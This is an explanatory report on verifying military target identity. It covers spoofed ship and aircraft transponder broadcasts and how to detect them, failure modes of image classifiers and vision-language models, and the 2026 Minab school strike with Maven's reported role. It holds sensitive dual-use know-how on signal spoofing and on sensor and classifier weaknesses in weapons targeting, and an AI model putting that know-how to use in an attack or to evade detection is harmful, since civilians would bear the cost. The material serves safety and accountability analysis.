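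| Quality | Codes for the accuracy and reliability of the position | Flags for accuracy and receiver integrity |
| Interval | At least once a second in flight | Usually 2 to 10 seconds under way |

The US rule requires a position accurate to within 0.05 nautical miles (93 metres). It also allows up to 0.6 seconds of uncorrected delay, during which an airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers another 150 metres. A 200-metre gap between a genuine broadcast and a perfect radar reading would therefore be unremarkable.

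### Faults, interference and falsification

Some wrong identities are clerical errors. Oceana's *AIS Spoofing Factsheet* (2023) describes how a country can reassign MMSI numbers but miss a ship, whose crew keep using a number they believe is theirs. Software that joins reports by MMSI may then draw a single track that jumps between two ships. Fowdur, of the German Aerospace Centre, studied how accidental corruption of the number could have a similar effect. Winkel and colleagues also found placeholder numbers attached to names such as "NATO SHIP". In each case, a real position is recorded under the wrong identity, which is called a misassociation.

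Wrong positions often come from interference with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces those signals with counterfeit ones, so the receiver calculates a false position and the transponder broadcasts it without any action by the crew.

Interference is now common near wars and well beyond them. On 25 November 2026, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, listed 43 affected airspace regions for the previous week, including Tehran, Baghdad, Warsaw, Helsinki and Bangkok. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) reports that EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during the approach to landing. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* describes a report by six countries, which found that interference affected nearly 123,000 flights over Poland,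 the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden between January and April 2025, and more than 27 percent of flights there in April. Near the Strait of Hormuz, interference affected up to 1,000 ships a day, according to Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

Other broadcasts are deliberately false. Nothing in an AIS message authenticates the MMSI, as *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) points out. C4ADS's *Joint Analytical Cell Releases New Report On Widespread MMSI Spoofing Activity* describes a fleet of squid-fishing boats that appear to have changed and shared names and used several MMSIs each. They apparently did this to hide illegal fishing, not to prepare an attack.

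### Are the successive positions possible?

The simplest check is to divide the distance between two broadcast positions by the time between them. If a cargo ship's broadcast position changes by 10 kilometres in two minutes, its implied speed is 83 metres per second, or about 160 knots, so at least one position, time or identity is wrong.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, applied this idea to AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels over about ten weeks. Their software marked a position as anomalous if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or lay more than 5 kilometres from a Kalman filter's prediction. About 98.5 percent of positions were within 5 kilometres of the prediction, but a rule that flagged a vessel for a single position outside that distance would have flagged 36 percent of the vessels.

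The researchers instead required at least 70 percent of the positions in a 30-minute window to be anomalous. That left 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7 percent. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none of which had reported spoofing, the software flagged a median of less than 0.1 percent of vessels and never more than 1 percent. The false-alarm rate is low, but the software misses any displacement under 5 kilometres and any episode shorter than half an hour. Nobody can calculate its detection rate because there is no independent record of where the ships really were.

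A turning ship can also stray from a straight-line prediction. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) combines a motion model for steady courses with one for steady turns, so that an ordinary turn does not count as a jump.

When an aircraft's reported movement is implausible, the fault is often in the receiver on the ground. In *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, Park, Lee and Son (2026) examined 607 million ADS-B reports from Northeast Asia. About 64,600 of them implied speeds above 650 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound. For each of these, they fitted a smooth curve to the aircraft's neighbouring reports and measured how far the suspect position lay from the curve. They also measured how far it lay from the previous report. Only about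 3,350, or 5 percent, failed both tests.

Most of the others lay on the aircraft's normal path, and the researchers attribute these to errors in the receivers' clocks. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second moves 250 metres between reports sent a second apart. If a receiver records them as 0.3 seconds apart, the airliner appears to be flying at 833 metres per second. Its reported position and identity are correct, and only the receiver's timing is wrong.

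The aircraft's quality codes were little help in detecting anomalies. During a five-week period when South Korea was warning pilots about unreliable satellite signals, more than 99 percent of the confirmed anomalies had codes that indicated a good position. A spoofed receiver can get a strong, clear signal and report high confidence in a false position. EASA treats low quality codes as a sign of jamming and impossible speeds as a possible sign of spoofing.

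### Do the parts of the message agree?

A ship that broadcasts a speed of 12 knots should move about 370 metres in a minute. If the positions it broadcasts show it moving two kilometres in that time, or not at all, they contradict the broadcast speed. The positions compared need to be several seconds apart. For an aircraft, errors of 93 metres in each of two positions taken one second apart could change the calculated speed by 186 metres per second.

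Researchers who study connected cars have tested such checks more systematically, because cars may one day brake in response to each other's broadcasts. *VeReMi* (2018) introduced the first public set of simulated true and false car messages, so that teams could compare their detectors on the same data. Its results suggest that combining several checks works better than using one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses five kinds of false message from this set, some easier for a receiver to notice than others.

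| False message | Does it contradict itself? |
|---|---|
| The same position every time | Yes, if the broadcast speed is not zero |
| A new random position every time | Yes, because the car appears to jump |
| A random speed | Yes, because the positions change at a different rate |
| The true position plus a fixed offset | No, because the whole path shifts together |
| True values sent late | No, unless the receiver knows when the car measured them |

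A fixed offset preserves every speed and turn, so a receiver can detect it only by measuring the sender's position some other way.

### Do the arrival times fit the claimed path?

The radio signal itself provides such a measurement, because it takes longer to arrive from farther away. In 2015, Schäfer, Lenders and Schmitt, in *Secure Track Verification*, showed how several ground receivers could use this to test a whole track. If an aircraft sends two messages, the time between their arrivals at a receiver should be

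arrival gap = sending gap + (d₂ − d₁)/c

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the two broadcast positions to the receiver and c is the speed of light.

Suppose two messages sent 12 seconds apart report that an aircraft flew 3 kilometres directly away from receiver A and towards receiver B. Radio waves take 10 microseconds to travel 3 kilometres, so the gap between the messages' arrivals should be 10 microseconds longer than 12 seconds at A and 10 microseconds shorter at B. If the messages come from a stationary transmitter on the ground, both receivers will measure the same gap. Changing when the messages are sent shifts both gaps equally, so the transmitter cannot reproduce the expected 20-microsecond difference by adjusting its timing.

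A sender could time its messages to fit any path at a single receiver, and some false paths at two. Schäfer and colleagues proved that, with perfect measurements, three receivers can verify any track on a flat surface and four can verify any track in the air. The receivers do not need synchronised clocks, because each compares only its own arrival times. In the older technique of multilateration, receivers calculate the transmitter's position from differences in arrival time between them, so their clocks must agree to within a few nanoseconds.

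Real clocks run slightly fast or slow. The researchers assumed a typical drift of 20 microseconds per second, which over 12 seconds would far exceed the 10-microsecond effect in the example. Their software therefore estimates each clock's drift from the messages and removes it. This correction is weaker on straight tracks, because an aircraft flying steadily away from a receiver adds the same extra delay every second, as a slow or fast clock would. Removing the drift can then also remove the evidence of a false track. Airliners at cruising height fly nearly straight for long periods. Schäfer and colleagues suggest spreading the receivers out and measuring their clocks' drift with aircraft they already trust.

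They tested the method on the paths of 1,000 real flights near Zurich, using 25 simulated receivers and a simulated stationary transmitter.

| Position reports | Result |
|---|---|
| 15, accepting every honest flight | Accepted 2.4% of false tracks |
| 15, rejecting every false track | Rejected 39.3% of honest flights |
| 25 | Rejected 1.4% of honest flights and accepted 1.2% of false tracks |
| More than 40 | No errors |

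The flight paths were real, but the researchers generated the transmission times, because ADS-B messages do not include them, and added random timing errors. Finding no errors in 1,000 flights is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3 percent. At the average arrival rate, collecting 25 messages would take about 46 seconds, and collecting 40 would take about 74 seconds.

A signal's frequency can also be used to check claimed movement. It rises slightly when the transmitter approaches the receiver and falls when it recedes, which is the Doppler effect. Schäfer, Leu and colleagues proposed this method in *Secure Motion Verification Using the Doppler Effect* (2016). ADS-B transmits at 1,090 megahertz, so an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second directly towards one receiver and away from another would produce frequencies about 1,800 hertz apart. A stationary transmitter would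 produce no difference. Comparing the two receivers' measurements also cancels any error in the transmitter's own frequency. For a ship moving at 10 metres per second and broadcasting near 162 megahertz, the difference would be only about 11 hertz, which is much harder to measure.

### Is anything there, and is it the right type?

Radar is the most direct way to check a broadcast position. The crew can compare the broadcast position with the radar track, using the same squared-distance test that matches two ships' tracks. A gap of a few hundred metres may come from delay and ordinary error, but a gap of several kilometres needs another explanation.

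SeafoodSource's *Global Fishing Watch SkyTruth warn of vessels falsifying coordinates* describes a tanker, the Kapitan Schemilkin, that broadcast false positions during two periods from early 2022. Satellite radar images showed no ship there at those times. Bergman (2021) found plausible AIS tracks that no vessel appeared to have broadcast. Such a track would pass every test of speed and turn, so only an independent observation could expose it. The absence of an object on radar is good evidence of a false track only if the radar could have detected the object at that range and height.

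Records can also help check a broadcast identity. On 22 November 2026, a large Iranian tanker called the Khat Shekan appeared on ship-tracking websites, and by the next day its signals placed it beyond a US blockade near the Strait of Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that it had no permanent ship number or earlier voyages and was missing from several databases. Analysts concluded that the position was very likely fake and that the ship might not exist.

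None of these checks verifies a ship's identity, since a real ship in the right place could still be using another's. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* addresses this by using small imperfections in each transmitter's signal, which a shore station can learn from past broadcasts. The station then checks whether a new signal matches any known transmitter and, if so, whether that transmitter belongs to the claimed ship. A ship broadcasting its own identity would presumably also fail this test if it had replaced a broken transponder.

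The crew can also compare a ship's movement with its broadcast type. Raymaker and colleagues note that large commercial ships sail well below 30 knots, while fast patrol boats reach 35 to 45. A ship broadcasting as a tanker and moving at 40 knots would be under their general limit of 60 but too fast for a tanker. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks* (2025) infers the type of moving ships from their tracks, but does not look for ships whose movement contradicts their broadcast type.

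### A failed check does not mean a hostile target

Each of these checks can show that something is wrong but not that the sender is an enemy, because interference, clock errors and clerical mistakes produce many of the same conflicts as deliberate falsification.

The positions reported by other traffic often indicate which explanation is likelier. Interference usually shifts the reported positions of many ships or aircraft at once, whereas a faulty transponder or a falsified message affects one. Raymaker and colleagues found 31 areas where ships' reported positions were repeatedly wrong at the same time, and at least 22 of these areas had strong evidence of spoofing. The affected ships in a typical area came from 30 countries and included five types of vessel, so they were very unlikely to be cooperating in a deception.

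Even this comparison can mislead. Winkel and colleagues flagged an event only when the reported positions of at least two ships jumped from the same area to almost the same point, yet ships around Amsterdam met this condition repeatedly, apparently every day. The researchers thought data errors might be responsible, and they stress that AIS data alone cannot establish who or what caused an anomaly.

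A failed check is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile when many other aircraft also fail. On 5 January 2026, Park and colleagues found false positions from 6 of the 14 aircraft (43 percent) that crossed one area over South Korea. Suppose 1 in 100 aircraft in such an area were hostile, and that every hostile aircraft and 43 percent of the others failed the check. A failure would then be only 1/0.43, or 2.3, times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for any other, and would raise the probability that the aircraft was hostile from 1 percent to 2.3 percent.

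Silence is weak evidence for the same reason. A study described by SeafoodSource found that 72 to 76 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. If three in four harmless boats broadcast nothing, a hostile boat can be at most 1.3 times as likely to be silent as a harmless one. Merchant crews may also have good reason to stop broadcasting. Hilotin (2026) reports in *Hormuz shipping mystery* that tankers carrying Saudi oil were switching off AIS in the Strait of Hormuz. That September, JMIC (2026), a centre that issues security advice to ships in the region, recorded three attacks on merchant vessels there in four days. It expected ships in the nearby Gulf of Oman to keep AIS on "unless constrained by security threats".

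*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), a study of connected cars, offers a sensible rule for these conflicts. A receiver compares a car's broadcast position with a rough distance estimated from its signal. If they disagree too much, the software discards the report but does not lower its trust in the car. The researchers had also tried lowering trust, but rejected that version because random measurement errors were reducing trust in honest cars. For an air-defence crew, the equivalent would be to stop relying on the broadcast without treating the mismatch as evidence that the target is hostile.

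### From civil traffic to air defence

The civil studies had more time than an air-defence crew would have. Raymaker and colleagues' software needs 30 minutes, in which an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 360 kilometres. Schäfer and colleagues' method takes 46 seconds to collect 25 reports, which is most of the minute available to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The studies also used widely spaced receivers, which a single warship or missile battery lacks unless other units share their data.

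Their error rates may not carry over either. In the VeReMi data, 30 percent of vehicles misbehave, according to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024). Suppose a check catches 95 percent of false senders and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. About 98 percent of its flags are correct if 30 percent of senders are false, but only about 9 percent are correct if one sender in 1,000 is false. Interference near a war can also make honest senders fail these checks far more often than they did in civil tests. A real adversary may be harder to detect than the stationary transmitter near Zurich, and Schäfer and colleagues warn that their proof does not cover an adversary that moves.

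Comparing broadcasts with radar is the method best suited to air defence, because air-defence units already have radar and can begin the comparison with the first few readings. If radar shows an object climbing along an airway exactly where an airliner's broadcast places it, the crew has a strong reason to hold fire. This doesn't prove the object is an airliner, because a military aircraft could broadcast its true position under a civil identity.

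The comparison can also expose a fault in the unit's own equipment. The misalignment that Iran reported in the Flight 752 case would have shifted the displayed position of an airliner 20 kilometres away by about 32 kilometres. If the crew had been able to see ADS-B positions beside their radar tracks, every airliner in range would have failed the check by the same angle, indicating that the radar was misaligned. A crew that treated a failed check as a sign of hostility would have mistaken all of those airliners for enemies.

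## How does image recognition mistake targets, and does a second source help?

A truck doesn't broadcast an identity that software can check, and a hostile drone is unlikely to broadcast one. Software often has to classify such targets from images taken by a colour camera, a thermal camera, or a radar that produces images of the ground. Image classifiers can be very accurate on images like those they were trained on, but in new surroundings their accuracy can fall sharply while their confidence scores stay high. A second sensor can help, but some systems that combine two sensors fail when they lose one.

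### From pixels to a confidence score

The software receives an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A detector is usually a neural network that finds objects in this grid, draws a box around each one and assigns it a class. Engineers train it on many images in which people have marked the objects. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its output matches those marks, without anyone specifying which features to use.

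For each object, the network calculates a raw score for every class on its list. Many networks then turn these scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

P(class) = e^(score for that class) / (sum of e^score over all classes)

Suppose a detector gives an object raw scores of 4 for "military truck", 2 for "civilian truck" and 0 for "tank". Softmax turns these into percentages by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all three exponentials. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so "military truck" gets 54.6/63, or 87 percent. A combine harvester, which is not on the list, might get lower raw scores of 0, −2 and −4. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the harvester also comes out as a military truck at 87 percent. As in Bayesian updating, the percentage only compares the listed classes with each other. Some detectors score each class separately,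 so all the scores can be low, but an unfamiliar object can still get a high score for one class.

### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. If it scores 1,000 objects at 90 percent, about 900 of those labels should be correct. These invented results show how one detector could be well calibrated in one place and overconfident in another.

| Confidence score | Objects in each place | Correct on familiar terrain | Correct on new terrain |
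|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 650 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 450 |

On the new terrain, the scores are too high by 25 and 15 percentage points. An operator who sees "90 percent" would expect one error in ten, but the actual rate would be more than one in three.

Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing 4, 2 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence for "military truck" from 87 to 67 percent. But the label stays the same, and choosing the right constant takes labelled images from the new terrain, which a force may not have.

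Even a calibrated score depends on the mix of objects in the test images. If half the trucks in those images were military, a truck that scored 90 percent in a town where one truck in 100 is military would have only about an 8 percent chance of being military.

### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Because the network learns its own features, it may learn to recognise the surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten vehicle types that researchers have used for more than 25 years. A modern network classified 99.1 percent of the images correctly. Shaya then blacked out the vehicle in every training and test image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. The network still classified 73.3 percent correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

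*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger radar dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. When the training and test images came from the same scenes, Shaya's network got 90.8 percent right, and it got 63.3 percent right when the vehicles were hidden. Shaya also trained the network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy was 96.8 percent on new images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent on the unfamiliar ones.

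Hiding the background raised accuracy on the unfamiliar scenes to 30.8 percent, so the background had been misleading the network. But accuracy was still very low, so most of the loss must have had other causes. A second network, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better on the unfamiliar scenes, at 16.8 percent.

Testers can look for such patterns in a classifier's errors. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used software that groups and describes images to speed up this search. The software grouped military images by their surroundings, but its descriptions of different groups overlapped.

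### Missing angles and missing types

A vehicle's radar image also changes with how steeply the radar looks down on it. Shaya trained networks on images from some angles and tested them on images from others, always with the same number of training images. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45.

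A military force may have images of some vehicles from every angle and of others from only a few. To simulate this, Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but images of ten other types only from 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9 percent of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4 percent when it had no images of any type at the test angle. It labelled 89.5 percent of them as one of the 30 familiar types. Shaya calls these "confident misidentifications", but the published results do not include confidence scores.

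This could be dangerous in a weapon. If its training images showed enemy vehicles from every angle but civilian vehicles from only a few, it could be more likely to mislabel civilian vehicles as enemy ones when viewing them from the missing angles. Shaya's tests could not measure this, because all 40 types were civilian. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests comparing the radar's angle, which the system already knows, with the angles in the training images for each possible type, and referring the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

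Better training images would still not settle whose vehicle it is, because armies and civilians drive many of the same trucks and pickups.

### Distance, weather and disguise

A truck that fills 60 by 20 pixels at one kilometre fills only 12 by 4 pixels at five kilometres, too few to show much detail. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) measured how distance affects vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *REOBench* (2025) tested detectors on overhead photographs altered in 12 ways, including cloud, haze, blur and noise. The table compares some of these results with Shaya's.

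| Change | Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes (Shaya) | Radar, 40 civilian vehicle types | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Viewing angle 45 degrees from training (Shaya) | Radar, 40 civilian vehicle types | 85% | 26% |
| Distance of 3 to 5 km instead of 1 km (Ranasinghe and colleagues, GPT-4o) | Eight military vehicle types | 73.6% | 36.4% |
| Simulated rain (Ranasinghe and colleagues, GPT-4o) | Computer-generated desert scenes | 64.2% | 61.2% |
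| Average of 12 alterations (*REOBench*, the SatMAE model) | Overhead photographs | 62.3 | 56.8 |

The last row uses mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. The sizes of the drops are therefore only roughly comparable. The average also combines very different results. SatMAE's score fell 3 points in haze and nearly 11 when the image scale changed. The small drop in rain may be due to chance, because the test used only 200 images and GPT-4o did slightly better in the rain when the question was asked a different way.

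*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that four common detectors performed steadily worse as images became more degraded. It proposes detectors that can sense when an image is degraded. A weapon could use that signal to hold fire.

An enemy may also change a target's appearance on purpose. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian trucks with zebra stripes, a pattern that training images are unlikely to contain. Engineers can train the detector to accept a wider range of vehicles as military, but it may then accept more civilian ones too, as happens with a wider class envelope for movement. Decoys cause a different problem, because the classifier can identify a decoy's appearance correctly and still mistake it for a real target. A sensor that measures something else, such as heat, may expose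 a decoy that copies only the target's appearance.

### Adding a second camera

Colour cameras work poorly in the dark, while thermal cameras can work day and night, so engineers often combine them. One method trains a single network that merges information from both images. Another trains a separate detector for each camera and combines their results. In *Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on street scenes with cars, bicycles and people. They then blanked one camera's image by reducing its contrast to zero. The scores are average precision, out of 100.

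| System | Both cameras | Thermal image blank | Colour image blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network that merges both images | 79.2 | 17.8 | 71.1 |
| Separate detectors, results combined afterwards | 79.2 | 69.2 | 79.2 |
| Two linked detectors that exchange information | 83.1 | 68.0 | 78.6 |

With both cameras working, the merged network and the separate detectors scored the same. When the thermal image went blank but the colour image stayed clear, the merged network's score fell to 17.8, because it had come to depend heavily on the thermal camera. A detector trained on colour images alone scored 68.6.

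On a second dataset, the merged network depended more on colour. It scored 87.6 with both images, 64.9 without thermal and 46.2 without colour, while the separate detectors never fell below 84. Designers therefore have to test a merged network with each sensor removed to find out which one it relies on.

The same research group had found a similar weakness in pedestrian detectors. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance* that one leading detector's average miss rate rose from 6.6 to 46.7 percent when it lost the thermal image, and from 5.6 to 80.9 percent at night. A weapon with this weakness could fail to detect civilians near a target.

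Their remedy was to degrade one of the two images in some training examples and train the network to give the same answer as for the undamaged pair. This cut their own detector's miss rate from 70.7 to 31.4 percent without the thermal image, and from 13.5 to 8.6 percent with both images. The improved detector still missed more than three times as many pedestrians without the thermal image as with it.

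A blank image is also easier to notice than a clear but misleading one, because software can measure contrast and warn the crew.

### Using disagreement to trigger a hold

Separate classifiers can also reveal disagreements, an advantage these experiments did not test. If the colour classifier labels a vehicle "military truck" and the thermal classifier labels it "civilian truck", the system can hold fire. A merged network gives only one answer, so the crew would not see the conflict.

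Suppose each classifier labels 10 percent of civilian vehicles as military and 10 percent of military vehicles as civilian, and the classifiers' errors are independent.

| Result | Out of 1,000 civilian vehicles | Out of 1,000 military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "military" | 10 | 810 |
| They disagree, so the system holds | 180 | 180 |
| Both answer "civilian" | 810 | 10 |

One classifier would label 100 of the civilian vehicles as military. Requiring two classifiers to agree cuts this to ten, but the system also holds on 180 military vehicles. The protection is much weaker if the errors share a cause, such as a misleading background that both cameras see.

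The design that scored best when both cameras worked may therefore be a poor choice for triggering a hold. Its two detectors share their highest-confidence predictions before producing a final result, so one detector's error can affect the other's result, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. A designer could use that system to find objects and two fully separate classifiers to check the label.

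### Birds and drones

Movement over time can also serve as a second source, and it is especially useful for telling drones from birds. In a single image, either may be a few dark pixels. *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024) reports that the two can also reflect radar about equally and fly at nearly the same speeds along similar paths, so their overall movement may not distinguish them. But a drone's spinning rotors and a bird's flapping wings add small frequency changes to the radar echo, known as micro-Doppler, which can help tell them apart.

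A moving part shifts the frequency of the radar echo by 2v/λ, where v is the part's speed towards the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a rotor tip moving at 100 metres per second shifts the echo by about 6,700 hertz, while a wingtip moving at 10 metres per second shifts it by about 670 hertz. The echoes also differ in rhythm, because a two-bladed rotor turning 100 times a second can produce 200 flashes a second, while a gull beats its wings about three times a second. The radar needs fine enough frequency resolution to detect these patterns. Much of the published research has used simulated echoes.

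*AVID* (2026), a dataset of small birds and drones in colour and infrared, measures how much the two classes overlap in the features that software extracts. An extra feature can reduce the errors this overlap causes. Suppose one feature follows a bell curve for each class, with the centres two standard deviations apart. If birds and drones are equally common, even the best classifier using only that feature will be wrong 16 percent of the time. Adding an independent feature, such as wingbeat rhythm, with centres four standard deviations apart would reduce this to about 1.3 percent.

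Cameras can also use movement to identify objects. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a system that detects birds of prey near wind turbines so that the turbines can shut down. The system classified 98.2 percent of individual images correctly. In 1.1 percent of cases it mistook another object for a bird, and in 0.7 percent it failed to recognise a bird. Paragliders could look like birds from some angles. When the system followed an object for three or four seconds, it could predict the species with more than 99 percent accuracy, because the object's changes in posture provided evidence that repeated images of the same pose would not have.

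A network that combined radar, sound and video did about as well in *A Multimodal Transformer Approach for UAV Detection and Aerial Object Recognition* (2025), classifying 98.1 percent of its test examples correctly. That figure doesn't show how accurate the network would be without one of the three. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out that two benchmarks for tracking drones from the ground contain no bad-weather footage, so a high score on them doesn't show how well a system would perform in fog.

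Recognising a drone also does not show what it is doing. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes software that infers a drone's purpose from its movement. In its movement profiles, delivery drones fly at 2 to 8 metres per second and attacking drones at 10 to 30. Some real delivery drones cruise at more than 25 metres per second, so a system that relied on these speeds could mistake a delivery for an attack. According to the profiles, an attack is most distinctive in its last five to eight seconds, which would leave a crew little time to check.

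### Vision-language models and military images

Vision-language models can name objects outside a fixed list of categories and explain their answers. This makes them attractive for identifying unusual vehicles, but a fluent explanation can be wrong. In one of Ranasinghe and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o labelled a tank in a rain-blurred image of a simulated desert as a boat, citing "the surrounding water".

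In *RRS-10K*, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 43 of these models on 10,738 satellite images of military sites such as airfields, ports and radar stations. The best model identified a site's general type 82 percent of the time and its use 67 percent of the time. On a separate set of questions about images with added noise, the best score was 80 percent. Newer models have since appeared and may do better.

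In one task, the models classified sites as civilian, military or dual-use. Scores ranged from 96.8 percent for Phi-3-Vision, a small model, to 30.3 percent for the much more capable GPT-5.4. Since the images came from military scenes, "military" was probably the right answer most of the time, and a model that nearly always chose it could have scored very well. The results therefore do not show how often these models would mistake a civilian site for a military one, the error that matters most here.

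The models were worst at drawing a box around an object described in words. GPT-5.4 did best, at 49.9 percent, and most of the others scored close to zero. Some otherwise strong models scored exactly zero, so their coordinate format may have been part of the problem. If the weakness is real, a model could describe an enemy vehicle correctly and then mark the wrong vehicle, which would be a misassociation.

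The wording of a question can also influence the answer. *SAMChat* (2025) found that mentioning "military" in the prompt gave the model a strong hint, much as "leading language" can influence a commander. Its own model, trained to spot military sites, still had difficulty with similar-looking civilian structures. *RSHallu* (2026) warns that asking where a ship is can lead a model to invent one when the image contains none. Lai and colleagues report more encouraging results on questions about absent objects, with a best score of 99.4 percent.

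*Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system for military robots in which a fast detector selects objects and a small vision-language model then checks them. The vision-language model may catch some of the detector's mistakes, but both use the same camera, so fog, a decoy or a misleading background can affect both.

Tests of military knowledge cannot replace tests on images. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave a language model and four Brazilian Air Force image analysts a written test on antennas and radio waves. The model matched the analysts' score of 8 out of 10 and took 7 minutes, compared with their average of 26. Neither the model nor the analysts had to identify a target in a picture.

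A model that declined to answer when unsure would give the crew a reason to hold fire. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) found that telling models to abstain when uncertain worked very well on everyday photographs. It did not work for classifying galaxies, because the models lacked the specialist knowledge to judge their uncertainty. Radar images and images of distant military vehicles may be more like the galaxy images than the everyday photographs, so developers would need to test abstention on them before relying on it.

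## What happens when the target is still, or is swapped for another?

Comparing a target's label with its movement works only if the target moves and the movement data still comes from the right object. Buildings don't move, and a drone crew that loses sight of a car may start following a different one when the view clears. Even if the crew never loses sight of the car, its movement may not show whether the label is correct, because an attacker crossing a city can drive much like someone running errands.

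### A building has no path to check

Barracks and schools don't move, so speed can't help tell one from the other, however often a sensor measures it. The label has to come from records such as satellite images, informants' reports and databases of sites, and these go out of date. If 2 percent of the sites on a list changed use each year and nobody updated the list, about 18 percent of the labels would be wrong after ten years.

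Newer images can reveal such changes. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that compares recent images with those used for an earlier estimate of the risk to civilians, and picks out details such as extra vehicles near a building. They also suggest software that recognises protective symbols such as the red cross. Australia's armed forces have tried such software in field experiments. It would help a marked hospital more than a school, which usually has no protective symbol. Movement around a building can also help identify it, since children arriving every morning suggest a school rather than a barracks, but only if someone watches the site before the attack.

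### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards compound. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites US officials, who said the air strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m., and the provincial governor, who said the school was hit an hour later. A resident told Amnesty that at around 10 staff had begun calling parents to collect their children.

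Counts of the dead differ. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave a figure of at least 175 in March and attributed the strike to a US "targeting error". Iranian state media reported 168 dead. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reported that investigators later counted 157, including 123 children.

The fullest public account of the error comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises that account. US databases had listed the site as a Guards facility for years. But satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

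One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The note never reached the people who planned the strike, just as the analysts' warning about children had not reached the troops in Uruzgan.

### What part did AI play?

According to this account, the school's label came from the old database entry, not from software that misread an image. Staff entered the site and other candidates into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the US company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps choose targets. The system recommended the site as a target for the first day.

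Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work said the company has since added functions that search for reasons to disqualify a target.

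Maven would probably have been involved in the strike whether the target was right or wrong, so its involvement alone is not evidence that it caused the mistake. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The officials' description of how staff used Maven is better evidence, but the officials are anonymous and the Pentagon has not published the review.

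Other safeguards were also weak. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it once had, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on any such Pentagon team reviewed the site before the launch.

### What remains disputed about Minab

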